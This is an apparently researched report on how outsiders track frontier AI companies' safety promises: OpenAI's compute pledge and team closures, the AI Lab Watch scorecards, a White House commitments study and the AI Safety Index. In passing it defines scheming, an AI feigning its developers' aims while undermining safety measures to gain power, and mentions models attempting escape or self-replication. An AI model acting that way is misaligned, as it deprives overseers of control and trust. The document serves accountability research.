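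OpenAI said that it had folded the team's researchers into its wider research arm. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw some merit in this but granted that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may well have more influence on it than a separate group would. But once they no longer share a budget, there is no single figure to compare with the promised 20%. Some researchers also left, and Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August 2024.

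### The reply to the senators

On 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what the actual percentage was if not.

The senators asked a good question but worded it so that OpenAI had to give the percentage only if it admitted that it wouldn't keep the promise. They also used the shortened version of the pledge, which leaves out "secured to date".

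Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise. BNN Bloomberg (2024) summarised this as 20% of the company's computing resources over multiple years, which again sounds like a share of all its compute. The letter more carefully described the commitment as "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", but the passage gave no figure for how much OpenAI had used so far.

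Kwon's letter also changed the pledge, replacing "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety" and "the next four years" with "a multi-year period". OpenAI added that it had always meant the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman made the same point in a post when the letter came out.

### Broken, ambiguous or spread across the company

The case that OpenAI broke its promise rests on the team's experience. OpenAI announced the team and the compute in the same sentence, then gave the team far less than 20% and refused its repeated requests for more. The refusals are the strongest evidence, because a low figure would mean little if the team had had no use for more compute.

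Under the pledge's literal wording, however, a breach is hard to prove before July 2027. Under the slowest schedule in the table, a team that got 1% or 2% of the compute in its first year would have received exactly what it was due. OpenAI also had a reason to spend late under its research plan. The company wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work, so it would need the most chips after it had built the researcher.

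That defence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement, however. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within the same four years, so compute that arrived mostly in the last few months would have been of limited use. If the company did plan to provide most of it late, it could have told the team, but the source who described the missing metrics said that nobody had.

OpenAI's explanation that the compute was for safety work throughout the company is partly right. In the 2023 post, OpenAI said that many teams would contribute to superintelligence alignment, so compute used for that purpose elsewhere in the company should count. But OpenAI also said that the new team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse and bias. It would therefore be odd to count compute used for that existing work toward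 the pledge.

The broader definition makes the promise much easier to keep. Suppose the invented lab uses 2 of its 100 units of compute for research on superintelligence, and already uses another 18 to filter out misuse and to train its chatbot on human feedback. Only 2% of its compute goes to the promised research, but if everything called safety counts, the figure is 20%. The lab can then keep its promise by relabelling compute it already uses, just as a lab can relabel staff.

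OpenAI seems to have broken the promise that its own team and most of the public thought it had made, though it can still deny breaking the literal one. The 2024 letter contains a looser version of the pledge but not the figures needed to determine whether OpenAI has met it.

### Mission Alignment and later reorganisations

OpenAI also closed a later team with "alignment" in its name, though it had not pledged compute to that team. Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, on 25 September 2024. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed the team in the preceding weeks and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

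*OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) describes the team as a safety unit. But an OpenAI spokesperson cited in Tom's Hardware Italia's *OpenAI dismette il team sulla missione aziendale* called it a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and the impact of AI. The spokesperson said the team had six or seven people and that their work would continue throughout the organisation. The company called the change a normal reorganisation for a business that moves quickly.

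If OpenAI's description is accurate, the closure had little effect on safety research, and the team should never have been counted as safety staff. Adding its seven people to the 15 FTEs that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gave for OpenAI would have raised that figure by almost half.

OpenAI explained both closures in much the same way, saying that the people had moved and the work would continue elsewhere. This may be true, since companies often reorganise. But OpenAI didn't specify where the Mission Alignment staff had gone, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they were still doing the same work.

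*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If outsiders can't confirm that a team exists, they are unlikely to be able to verify how much compute it gets.

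### Who could have noticed, and when

OpenAI's leaders set the compute budget, so they were in a position to know first about the gap between the pledge and the team's allocation. With quarterly reviews, they should have seen it by the autumn of 2023. The team could see how little compute it was getting, but without a schedule it couldn't show that it was behind.

Sutskever was both a director and the team's co-leader, which gave the board an unusual source of information. He stepped down from the board after Altman's return. The pledge didn't require anyone to tell the other directors how much compute the team had received.

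People outside OpenAI had to rely on insiders to talk, and the company's exit agreements discouraged that. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign a strict non-disparagement clause that let OpenAI take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they criticised it in public. Anyone who refused to sign would also lose the equity. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's equity, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

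Leike's posts of 17 May 2024 were a clear public sign of trouble. Kahn's article followed four days later, ten and a half months after the pledge. Without the resignations, the shortfall might have stayed hidden for much longer.

### The missing terms

The pledge lacked a defined total. OpenAI could have stated how much compute it had secured by 5 July 2023, or, if that was commercially sensitive, given the number to an auditor in confidence. Measuring compute in hours on a specified type of chip, with older chips counted for less, would have prevented the company from meeting the target with its worst hardware. The pledge would also have needed a rule for which work counted towards the 20%, so that OpenAI couldn't widen the definition later.

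The pledge also lacked a schedule. Because OpenAI already budgeted compute by the quarter, it could have promised a minimum for each of the 16 quarters. A company that expected to need most of the compute late could have set low minimums at first and higher ones later, provided it published the plan at the start.

OpenAI also had no duty to report on the pledge. A short quarterly statement of the compute promised and the compute used would have revealed any shortfall without disclosing much about the research.

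Finally, the pledge named nobody to receive such a report. The senators asked for information a year later but didn't get a number. A board committee or an outside auditor with access to the company's records could have checked the figures and asked why requests for compute were being refused. If the pledge had set a minimum for the first quarter and named somebody to check it, a shortfall could have been found in October 2023, while Sutskever was still on the board.

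## AI Lab Watch, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI did not name anyone to check its compute pledge, which left the job to outsiders. One of them was Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who ran the website AI Lab Watch from April 2024 to September 2025. He graded frontier labs on a safety scorecard and kept separate lists of their commitments and of times they had misled people or broken promises. He had no access to the labs' records, so he relied on public information.

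### A one-person project

Stein-Perlman launched the site on 30 April 2024. In the launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he wrote that he had collected actions labs could take to make AI safer and evaluated several labs against them. The project had no funding or parent organisation, and he worked on it alone apart from help with web development. A reader said that people had talked about such a site for a while but nobody had been willing to go through the pain of making it.

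He had wanted public attention, but realised some weeks before the launch that he wasn't going to get it. He went ahead mainly to find out from readers whether the project was worth continuing. When one of them suggested a simpler version that people could share, he answered that a scorecard built for attention would also need more widely acceptable criteria with less focus on existential risk, the backing of a credible organisation, and scoring by recognised experts. He expected somebody else to produce one soon. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index later took much the same form.

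In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard, writing in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he had redone the content from scratch. According to a commenter on the launch post, Anthropic and OpenAI had come out as the least bad in 2024, but by July 2025 Google DeepMind was second and OpenAI third. Because the criteria were different, this doesn't show that DeepMind had improved or that OpenAI had got worse. The 2024 version had a deployment category that seemed to one reader to penalise companies for releasing their models openly. The 2025 version had no category of that name, and its nearest equivalent covered preventing catastrophic misuse of models that customers use through a company's own servers.

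### The 2025 scorecard

AI Lab Watch (2025) covered seven companies in seven categories. For each category, Stein-Perlman described what a company should do and broke this down into narrower criteria. He scored the companies on each criterion and combined the weighted scores into a percentage for each category and then an overall score. He based the weights on how much a subject currently mattered for safety and on how much his criteria could reveal about it. An important subject could therefore get a low weight if there was little public evidence.

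Risk assessment, the heaviest category, covered tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Scheming means that an AI system pretends to have the aims its developers want while undermining safety measures to gain power, and companies earned points for preparing to prevent or catch it. Extreme security meant protecting model weights and code even from the world's most capable hacking organisations. Planning was about being ready for dangerous capabilities to arrive soon and for safety to turn out to be difficult. These were the scores on 13 July 2025:

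| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
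| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Anthropic's overall score is the sum of its category scores, each multiplied by the category's weight. Its 44% in risk assessment, which has a weight of 27, adds 11.9 points, and its 68% in safety research, which has a weight of 14, adds 9.5. Information sharing adds 2.8, misuse prevention 1.4, planning 0.8, scheming 0.6 and security 0.4. The total is about 27, and more than three-quarters of it comes from risk assessment and safety research.

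Even the highest overall score was very low, partly because of what Stein-Perlman chose to measure. Scheming, misuse and extreme security made up 45% of the total weight, and the best score in any of the three was Anthropic's 12% for misuse. These categories mostly covered preparation for more capable models, so a company could handle its current products responsibly and still score badly.

The oddest result was in information sharing, where xAI got 28%, close to OpenAI's 32% and well ahead of DeepMind's 13%. This category supplied about three-quarters of xAI's overall score. Companies were supposed to share information about incidents, risks and capabilities, but also to keep some of their capabilities research private. A company that published little research of any kind might have earned some points for the latter.

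He kept adjusting the scores after July. By the time he stopped, xAI and Meta had each risen from 1% to 6% for risk assessment, OpenAI had risen from 5% to 9% for misuse prevention, and DeepMind had fallen from 56% to 52% for safety research. xAI had published a risk management framework and its first model card (a document describing a model and its tests) shortly before he stopped, which may explain its gain, although he called the framework "dreadful" in the title of a blog post.

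### Research output instead of staff numbers

None of the seven categories covered how many people a company employs on safety, or what share of its money or compute they get. The closest was "boosting safety research". To score well, a company had to do research on extreme risks, publish it for the benefit of other companies, and help outside researchers by mentoring them and giving them deep access to its models. One of the narrower criteria might have covered resources, but Stein-Perlman mentioned no such criterion when he described the category.

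The 2024 scorecard gave no credit for OpenAI's compute pledge either. A commenter on the launch post objected that the company had made a "huge commitment" by promising 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team. Stein-Perlman replied that such commitments were worth noticing, but that this one wasn't huge because it covered a fixed amount of compute and had a four-year deadline. He added that he would be glad if a lab really did commit 20% of its compute to safety, and that even 5% would be nice.

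Another reply in the same discussion claimed that OpenAI employees outside the team had been complaining that it had too much compute. Leike said publicly in mid-May 2024 that the team had been struggling to get compute. Both could be true, since people who compete for the same chips may disagree about who has too many. Still, the differing accounts show why Stein-Perlman was sensible to rely on the published terms instead of gossip from inside the company.

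His research scores put Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta in the same order as the outside staff estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. This is weak confirmation, because that analysis also drew on the labs' published research. A lab with many safety researchers who publish nothing would rank low by both methods.

The research score also can't replace a ratio, because it doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the company. If the invented lab with 60 alignment researchers among 800 research staff hired another 800 people to make its models more capable, alignment researchers would fall from 7.5% of research staff to under 4%. Its research score would stay the same as long as the 60 kept publishing and helping outsiders.

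### Doubts about the numbers

Stein-Perlman wrote on the home page that "the scores on particular criteria and the weights are largely judgment calls" and that he endorsed the words more than the numbers. When he announced the 2025 version, he again said he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

A reader asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. He replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, and that he didn't know how to make them less prominent without losing what they conveyed. One of the site's designers added that without the table readers would face a huge amount of prose, and that the scores helped them find where companies differed most. These are good reasons to use the table as an index, but they don't justify treating the gap between 27% and 21% as a measurement.

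Another reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. A company that took every action on the list would presumably score 100%. A score of 50% is harder to interpret. It doesn't mean that a company has removed half of the danger, and two companies could reach it by taking different actions.

The category weights had little effect on the ranking, though they are easy to criticise. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would score about 26%, DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. The order of the seven companies would stay the same, except that Meta and xAI would tie. No set of weights could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, because Anthropic scored higher in every category. DeepMind could overtake Anthropic only if scheming, security and planning counted for much more than they did.

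The scores within the categories mattered more. If another assessor had given Anthropic 22% for risk assessment instead of 44%, it would have lost nearly all of its lead over DeepMind. Nobody else scored the companies on the same criteria, so it is unknown how closely a second assessor would have agreed with him.

Security was the clearest case of something Stein-Perlman couldn't measure. After the launch, one reader pointed out that Google had much more experience protecting its assets than OpenAI or Anthropic, and another mentioned that Google used physical security keys for logging in, which other companies didn't reliably do. Stein-Perlman also had the impression that Google was better, but said this was hard to capture with objective criteria based on public information, and asked for suggestions. A year later DeepMind scored 5% for extreme security and Anthropic 3%, so any advantage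 Google had barely showed. This may be partly because the standard was so high that even a company with good ordinary security would fail it.

Anthropic and OpenAI did relatively well on their actions, but the same reader thought their position in the industry gave them bad incentives. Google employees hold shares in Alphabet, the parent company, so most of their earnings don't depend on AI in the short term. People at a company that sells little besides AI have more to lose from a slowdown. Even with better data, a list of actions would leave out these incentives, which may affect whether a company keeps taking those actions.

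### What he wanted labs to promise

On 29 May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike's public complaint, Stein-Perlman announced a page listing the labs' commitments. The page was separate from the scorecard, and listing a promise there did not itself earn a lab points. He considered it the site's best reference page and planned to keep it up to date.

In the announcement on AI Lab Watch, he argued that a lab taking a good action should usually also announce that it is doing so and, where relevant, demonstrate it. This draws attention to the action, makes the lab more likely to follow through, earns it some credit and may lead other labs to copy it. He also wanted labs to explain their plans for various situations and to keep these plans distinct from binding commitments.

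The argument applies well to safety staffing. A lab that doesn't disclose its large safety team gets no credit for it and puts no pressure on competitors. The labs that told Olson her estimates were too low were in roughly this position, because they had announced that their safety work was extensive but hadn't demonstrated it.

Stein-Perlman accepted that people disagree about the risks of AI, but he thought labs could still make promises that were conditional on warning signs. A lab that considers a danger unlikely gives up little by promising to act if signs of it appear. Some measures would burden a lab acting alone and achieve little, but would be useful if every frontier lab adopted them. For these, he proposed that a lab promise to act once it had assurance that the others would too, and explain what assurance it would accept. Without that explanation, a lab could always claim that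 it wasn't sure about its competitors.

He also listed good commitments that no lab had made. One was to stop deploying a model after it had demonstrably tried to escape. No lab had promised anything concrete about external auditors, such as using them to assess risks before a release. None had promised never to use non-disparagement agreements or otherwise discourage people from publishing their concerns, except to protect trade secrets and dangerous information. The non-disparagement terms in OpenAI's exit agreements had come to light earlier the same month.

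### Promises kept on paper

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* drew on Stein-Perlman's assessment of how well they had kept them. He thought that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

Stein-Perlman's example was bug bounties. The companies had promised incentives for outsiders to find and report problems, but had worded the promise so vaguely that a programme excluding many problems with the models arguably complied. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had bounty programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Transformer also presented OpenAI's exclusion of model issues from its programme as a failure to meet the commitment. That seems inconsistent with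 Stein-Perlman's point about the wording, and it is more accurate to call OpenAI's programme weak than the promise broken.

The article also reported that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments explicitly mention. Meta replied that it didn't test for this specifically but did assess its models' ability to carry out cyber operations on their own, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

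Stein-Perlman was harsher about the safety policies that companies published in time for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Many companies had promised to have a policy by then, and by his count about half did. In comments that month, he called such policies "mostly toothless". In the laziest possible version, he wrote, a company sets vague or extremely high danger thresholds, doesn't specify its tests, promises to make the model safe without saying how, and provides no accountability. He thought the new policies from Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon were basically like that, while some earlier policies were slightly better in places. He added that companies' other commitments weren't meaningful either.

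He thought a strong policy would include tests hard enough to find dangerous capabilities. Skilled testers would also try to break the safeguards, and a safeguard would count as adequate only if they failed or had to put in so much work that the model was no help. An external auditor would review the policy and the test results and comment on them publicly. Most existing policies had no such auditor.

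After the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety testing, he wrote that the company was breaking its commitments and being deceptive about its practices. He objected that OpenAI had promised careful tests before release and was doing them badly. But he didn't conclude that it should delay its releases, because a company might reduce the risk of misuse as much and more cheaply by, for example, using stricter filters in the first weeks after a launch.

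### Corrections and disputes

He worked alone from public documents and sometimes got things wrong. When a reader challenged his criticism of xAI's draft framework, he conceded that the reader was mostly right about the tests and thresholds and apologised for his sloppiness. After looking again, he said the misuse thresholds seemed "very reasonably low". He still worried that xAI would test its safeguards too gently, for instance by checking that the model refused dangerous requests without having anyone try hard to get round the refusals.

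A reader of the launch post had seen a news article reporting that only DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) access to a model before release, and suggested tracking this. Stein-Perlman replied that he already had a criterion covering outside testers' access, but that DeepMind didn't deserve much credit because, as far as he could tell, the institute had received only a version with its safety training and filters in place. Testers with that version can check how the finished product behaves, but they learn less about what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

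He also suspected that Politico was wrong and that the labs had never committed to giving the institute early access, but the exchange didn't settle the question. If the labs had promised access, all but DeepMind had broken their word; otherwise they had only been unhelpful, and it would have been unfair to list them in a tracker as having breached a commitment.

His own checks were sometimes quick too. When companies made new commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, he went through them paragraph by paragraph in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* and noted which companies were already complying. He warned that the notes were off the top of his head and invited corrections. That is reasonable for a same-day post, but one person's memory is weak evidence of whether a company has kept its commitments.

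### The advantage of saying nothing

In July 2024 Stein-Perlman added a page of what he called integrity incidents at the labs. A reader of the announcement, AI Lab Watch's *New page*, was pleasantly surprised by how short the section on DeepMind was and asked how much to read into that. Stein-Perlman said a bit, but noted that he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and that his circle was especially aware of what happened at Anthropic. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic talked more in public and made more commitments, which was good but gave them more opportunities to be caught out. He knew of no incidents at xAI apart from Elon Musk's personal conduct, because the company never talked about safety, and he warned readers not to infer that it was trustworthy.

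The integrity page's list of broken promises complicates his advice to announce good actions. A lab that makes ten promises and breaks one appears on the list, while a lab that makes none does not. The scorecard, by contrast, gave companies no credit for anything they didn't disclose. In July 2025 xAI scored zero in four of the scorecard's seven categories. Reading the page and the scorecard together therefore gives a fairer picture than reading either alone, though neither can reveal good work that a company keeps private.

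He wanted to add an overall comparison of the labs' integrity but gave up because he had little confidence in his broad judgements on the subject, and even less in those he could justify to other people. Readers therefore had a list of incidents but no way to tell how serious a company's record was overall. He did think DeepMind deserved a little credit for mostly not getting caught lying or breaking promises.

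### The end of the project

His last blog post for the site, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), was about the companies' lobbying. In September 2025 he also put a notice on the home page that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return to it or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason there, and he didn't link the decision to his statement at the launch that feedback would determine whether he kept spending most of his time on the project or mostly dropped it.

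Stein-Perlman now describes himself as researching donation opportunities and lists AI Lab Watch as a previous project. The organisations he has recommended to donors include METR and The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. He hasn't named either as a successor to AI Lab Watch, and nobody appears to have taken over the site.

The scores therefore describe the companies as they were in the summer of 2025. The commitments page is still useful when a company changes the wording of a promise, because it records the earlier version. But no one updates the page, so readers have to look elsewhere for what the labs promised, rewrote or dropped in 2026.

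## The White House commitments study and the AI Safety Index

AI Lab Watch depended on one person and stopped when he did. Two other efforts to grade AI companies have had more people and more formal methods. One is an academic study, published in August 2025, of promises companies had made to the White House. The other is the AI Safety Index, a scorecard the Future of Life Institute has issued four times since December 2024. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

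### Thirty indicators for eight commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments include testing models before release, protecting model weights, and reporting publicly on what a model can and can't do.

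The commitments didn't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers broke them down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. For example, the seventh commitment promises to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children, so it has four indicators. A company got 1 point for an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. All indicators count equally, so public reporting, with seven, has more than three times the weight of bug bounties, with two.

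The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as model cards, research papers, blog posts and product policies. They excluded news reports, leaks and outside analysis. After reading each company's main documents, they used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more and checked the links it returned.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, backing each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous because two people who each randomly awarded points 53% of the time would agree on about half the scores. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, so better scorers might not have agreed much more often.

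The scope of the promises also changed. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4, while the September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's main model at the end of 2024, but a July signatory whose model was still weaker than GPT-4 could argue that its promises had never taken effect.

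### The scores

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Anthropic had 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed a year later than most of the others. The mean was 53.3%. The averages for the separate commitments varied a great deal:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
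|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | 3 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% |
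| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from how Palantir, a data analysis company, was scored. The tables credit it with all three security indicators, which gives an average of 22.9%, while the text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero, which gives 16.7%. The lower figure is probably the intended one, because the text also states that no company got full marks and gives Palantir an overall score without those three points. The average overall score is 53% either way.

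The order of the leading companies is less certain than it looks from the percentages. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft rank in that order, with one point between each company and the next, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company. If the eight commitments were weighted equally, rather than the 30 indicators, OpenAI and Anthropic would stay first and second, but Microsoft would pass Google.

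The gap between the top six and the rest is much larger. The top six averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. The six are also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Membership helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, but that point adds only 3.3 percentage points to a company's score, so most of the gap must have other causes. Large developers publish more about their models, and some of the promises made little sense for companies that mainly use other companies' models.

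### What public evidence can establish

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise, since only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The low security score therefore shows that companies disclose little about how they protect model weights, but it is weak evidence of how well they protect them. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed description of the defences could help an attacker. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

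A point also doesn't prove compliance. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Eight companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they met the indicators for marking such content by default. This raised each company's score by up to 13 percentage points.

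The rule against using news reports helped companies that had been publicly criticized, because the study scored companies only on their own documents. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research in a period when it disbanded its Superalignment team and Leike publicly complained that the team lacked compute. The point is defensible because OpenAI did publish safety research, but the method couldn't take a complaint like Leike's into account.

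These limits help explain why Stein-Perlman thought in 2024 that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, while the study's average is only 53%. He considered whether the companies' conduct fitted the loose wording, whereas the study's scores depended on whether they had published evidence of it, so a company that kept its promises without publishing evidence would meet his standard but not the study's.

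The indicator on trust and safety teams is the closest to a measure of safety staffing. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it gave the team adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a much smaller AI company, passed. Both had built safety assessments into their launch preparations for models and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Because evidence of authority was enough, a company could earn the point without disclosing the size of its team. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed, although each said far more about safety in general than Inflection did.

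Some companies had published their own accounts of how they were keeping the commitments, but the researchers didn't always accept them. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty programme but hadn't said that the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers preferred an Anthropic web page that lists each of the company's commitments beside the actions it has taken. They recommend that future commitments define what counts as completion, differ by type of company, and require a public report, for instance after six months.

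The 2023 commitments had no monitor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The AI Safety Index relies more heavily on expert judgement. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains:

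- Risk assessment is about tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders take part in them.
- Current harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks are the companies' published rules for handling severe risks.
- Existential safety is about plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability includes company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
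- Information sharing ranges from technical documentation to positions on regulation.

The institute then sent the evidence to seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Each reviewer gave a grade from A+ to F to the domains that matched their expertise, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

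This method can use evidence that the White House study could not include, such as lawsuits and investigative journalism, so a company has less control over its grade. It also lets experts give a serious failure more weight than several minor successes. But readers can't reconstruct a grade from the indicators. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so a C could mean that every reviewer gave the company a C or that half gave it a B and half a D.

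The two projects also handle missing information differently. The White House study gave companies zeros when it found no evidence about the security of their model weights. The institute chose not to grade this kind of security spending because companies rarely disclose it. This avoids mistaking secrecy for negligence but leaves a major safeguard out of the grade. Both projects have to take most company statements on trust.

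### Summer 2025 and Summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in July of that year, covered seven companies with 33 indicators and six reviewers. These are the results of the two summer editions:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) |
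| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not included | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not included | F (0.33) |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. A D- starts at 0.7, so xAI failed by 0.05. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and the 2026 report lists its grade as a C in the tables but a C+ in one passage.

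According to the institute, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after the winter 2025 edition, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta was fifth in summer 2025, so it gained one place over the full year. The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and more testing.

xAI lost most ground in governance, where it went from C- to F, and did worse in information sharing and current harms too. Reviewers cited reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. Some of the fall may be due to a change in method, because the 2026 edition was the first to include an indicator for major safety incidents. But that indicator belongs to current harms and can't explain the drop in governance.

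Six of the seven companies graded in both the summer 2025 and 2026 editions scored higher in 2026, even though the reviewers complained that the leading companies were retreating from their commitments. The standards are meant to be absolute, so the higher scores could reflect real improvement, but they could also reflect differences in grading. Only four of the six summer 2025 reviewers were on the 2026 panel, and reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked. Anthropic's gain of 0.02 is too small to be meaningful, and even OpenAI's gain of 0.18 could come from the change of reviewers.

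The Future of Life Institute describes the index as biannual, so a new edition would be due around the end of 2026. In early December, the institute's home page listed the Summer 2026 edition under its recent projects and showed no later one.

### What companies told the institute about safety staff

The institute supplements public evidence with a company survey that includes questions about safety staff. The institute asks companies to name any teams that work mainly on technical AI safety research, describe their work, and give the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and engineers. It also asks them to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish work on the safety of current products from longer-term research.

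This question is well designed because it avoids double counting, accounts for part-time work, and separates two kinds of safety work that companies tend to combine. But it doesn't cover the size of the company's technical staff, so even a complete answer wouldn't give a ratio. It also excludes policy, security, and trust and safety staff.

Few companies have disclosed how many people work on safety. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published survey answers from three companies. xAI reported three full-time equivalents on a team that combined longer-term research with work such as preventing jailbreaks, and one more in product safety. Zhipu AI said the information was confidential. OpenAI mentioned multiple teams but did not give their size. At the time, the institute was advising OpenAI to rebuild the safety staff it had lost.

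xAI's answer supports the Washington Post's later report that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources and the survey answer came from the company, so the two together are good evidence. They also show that a company can disclose this number without obvious damage to its business, though xAI didn't complete the 2026 survey.

Five of the nine companies did: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Only Z.ai gave the Future of Life Institute a number, "10+", for a team that works on the safety of current products. That figure is a minimum for one team and gives little information about long-term research. Anthropic listed teams for alignment, interpretability, safeguards and testing for dangerous capabilities, but not their sizes. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects and named two leaders, including Johannes Heidecke.

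OpenAI's answer was soon out of date, since Heidecke was leaving by July and the fate of Preparedness, the first team on the list, was in dispute by August. A yearly staff count would have been more useful than a list of team names, because a company can merge or rename teams without changing how many people do the work. If the three leading companies had answered the question in full, outsiders would have had their first comparable figures for technical safety staff there.

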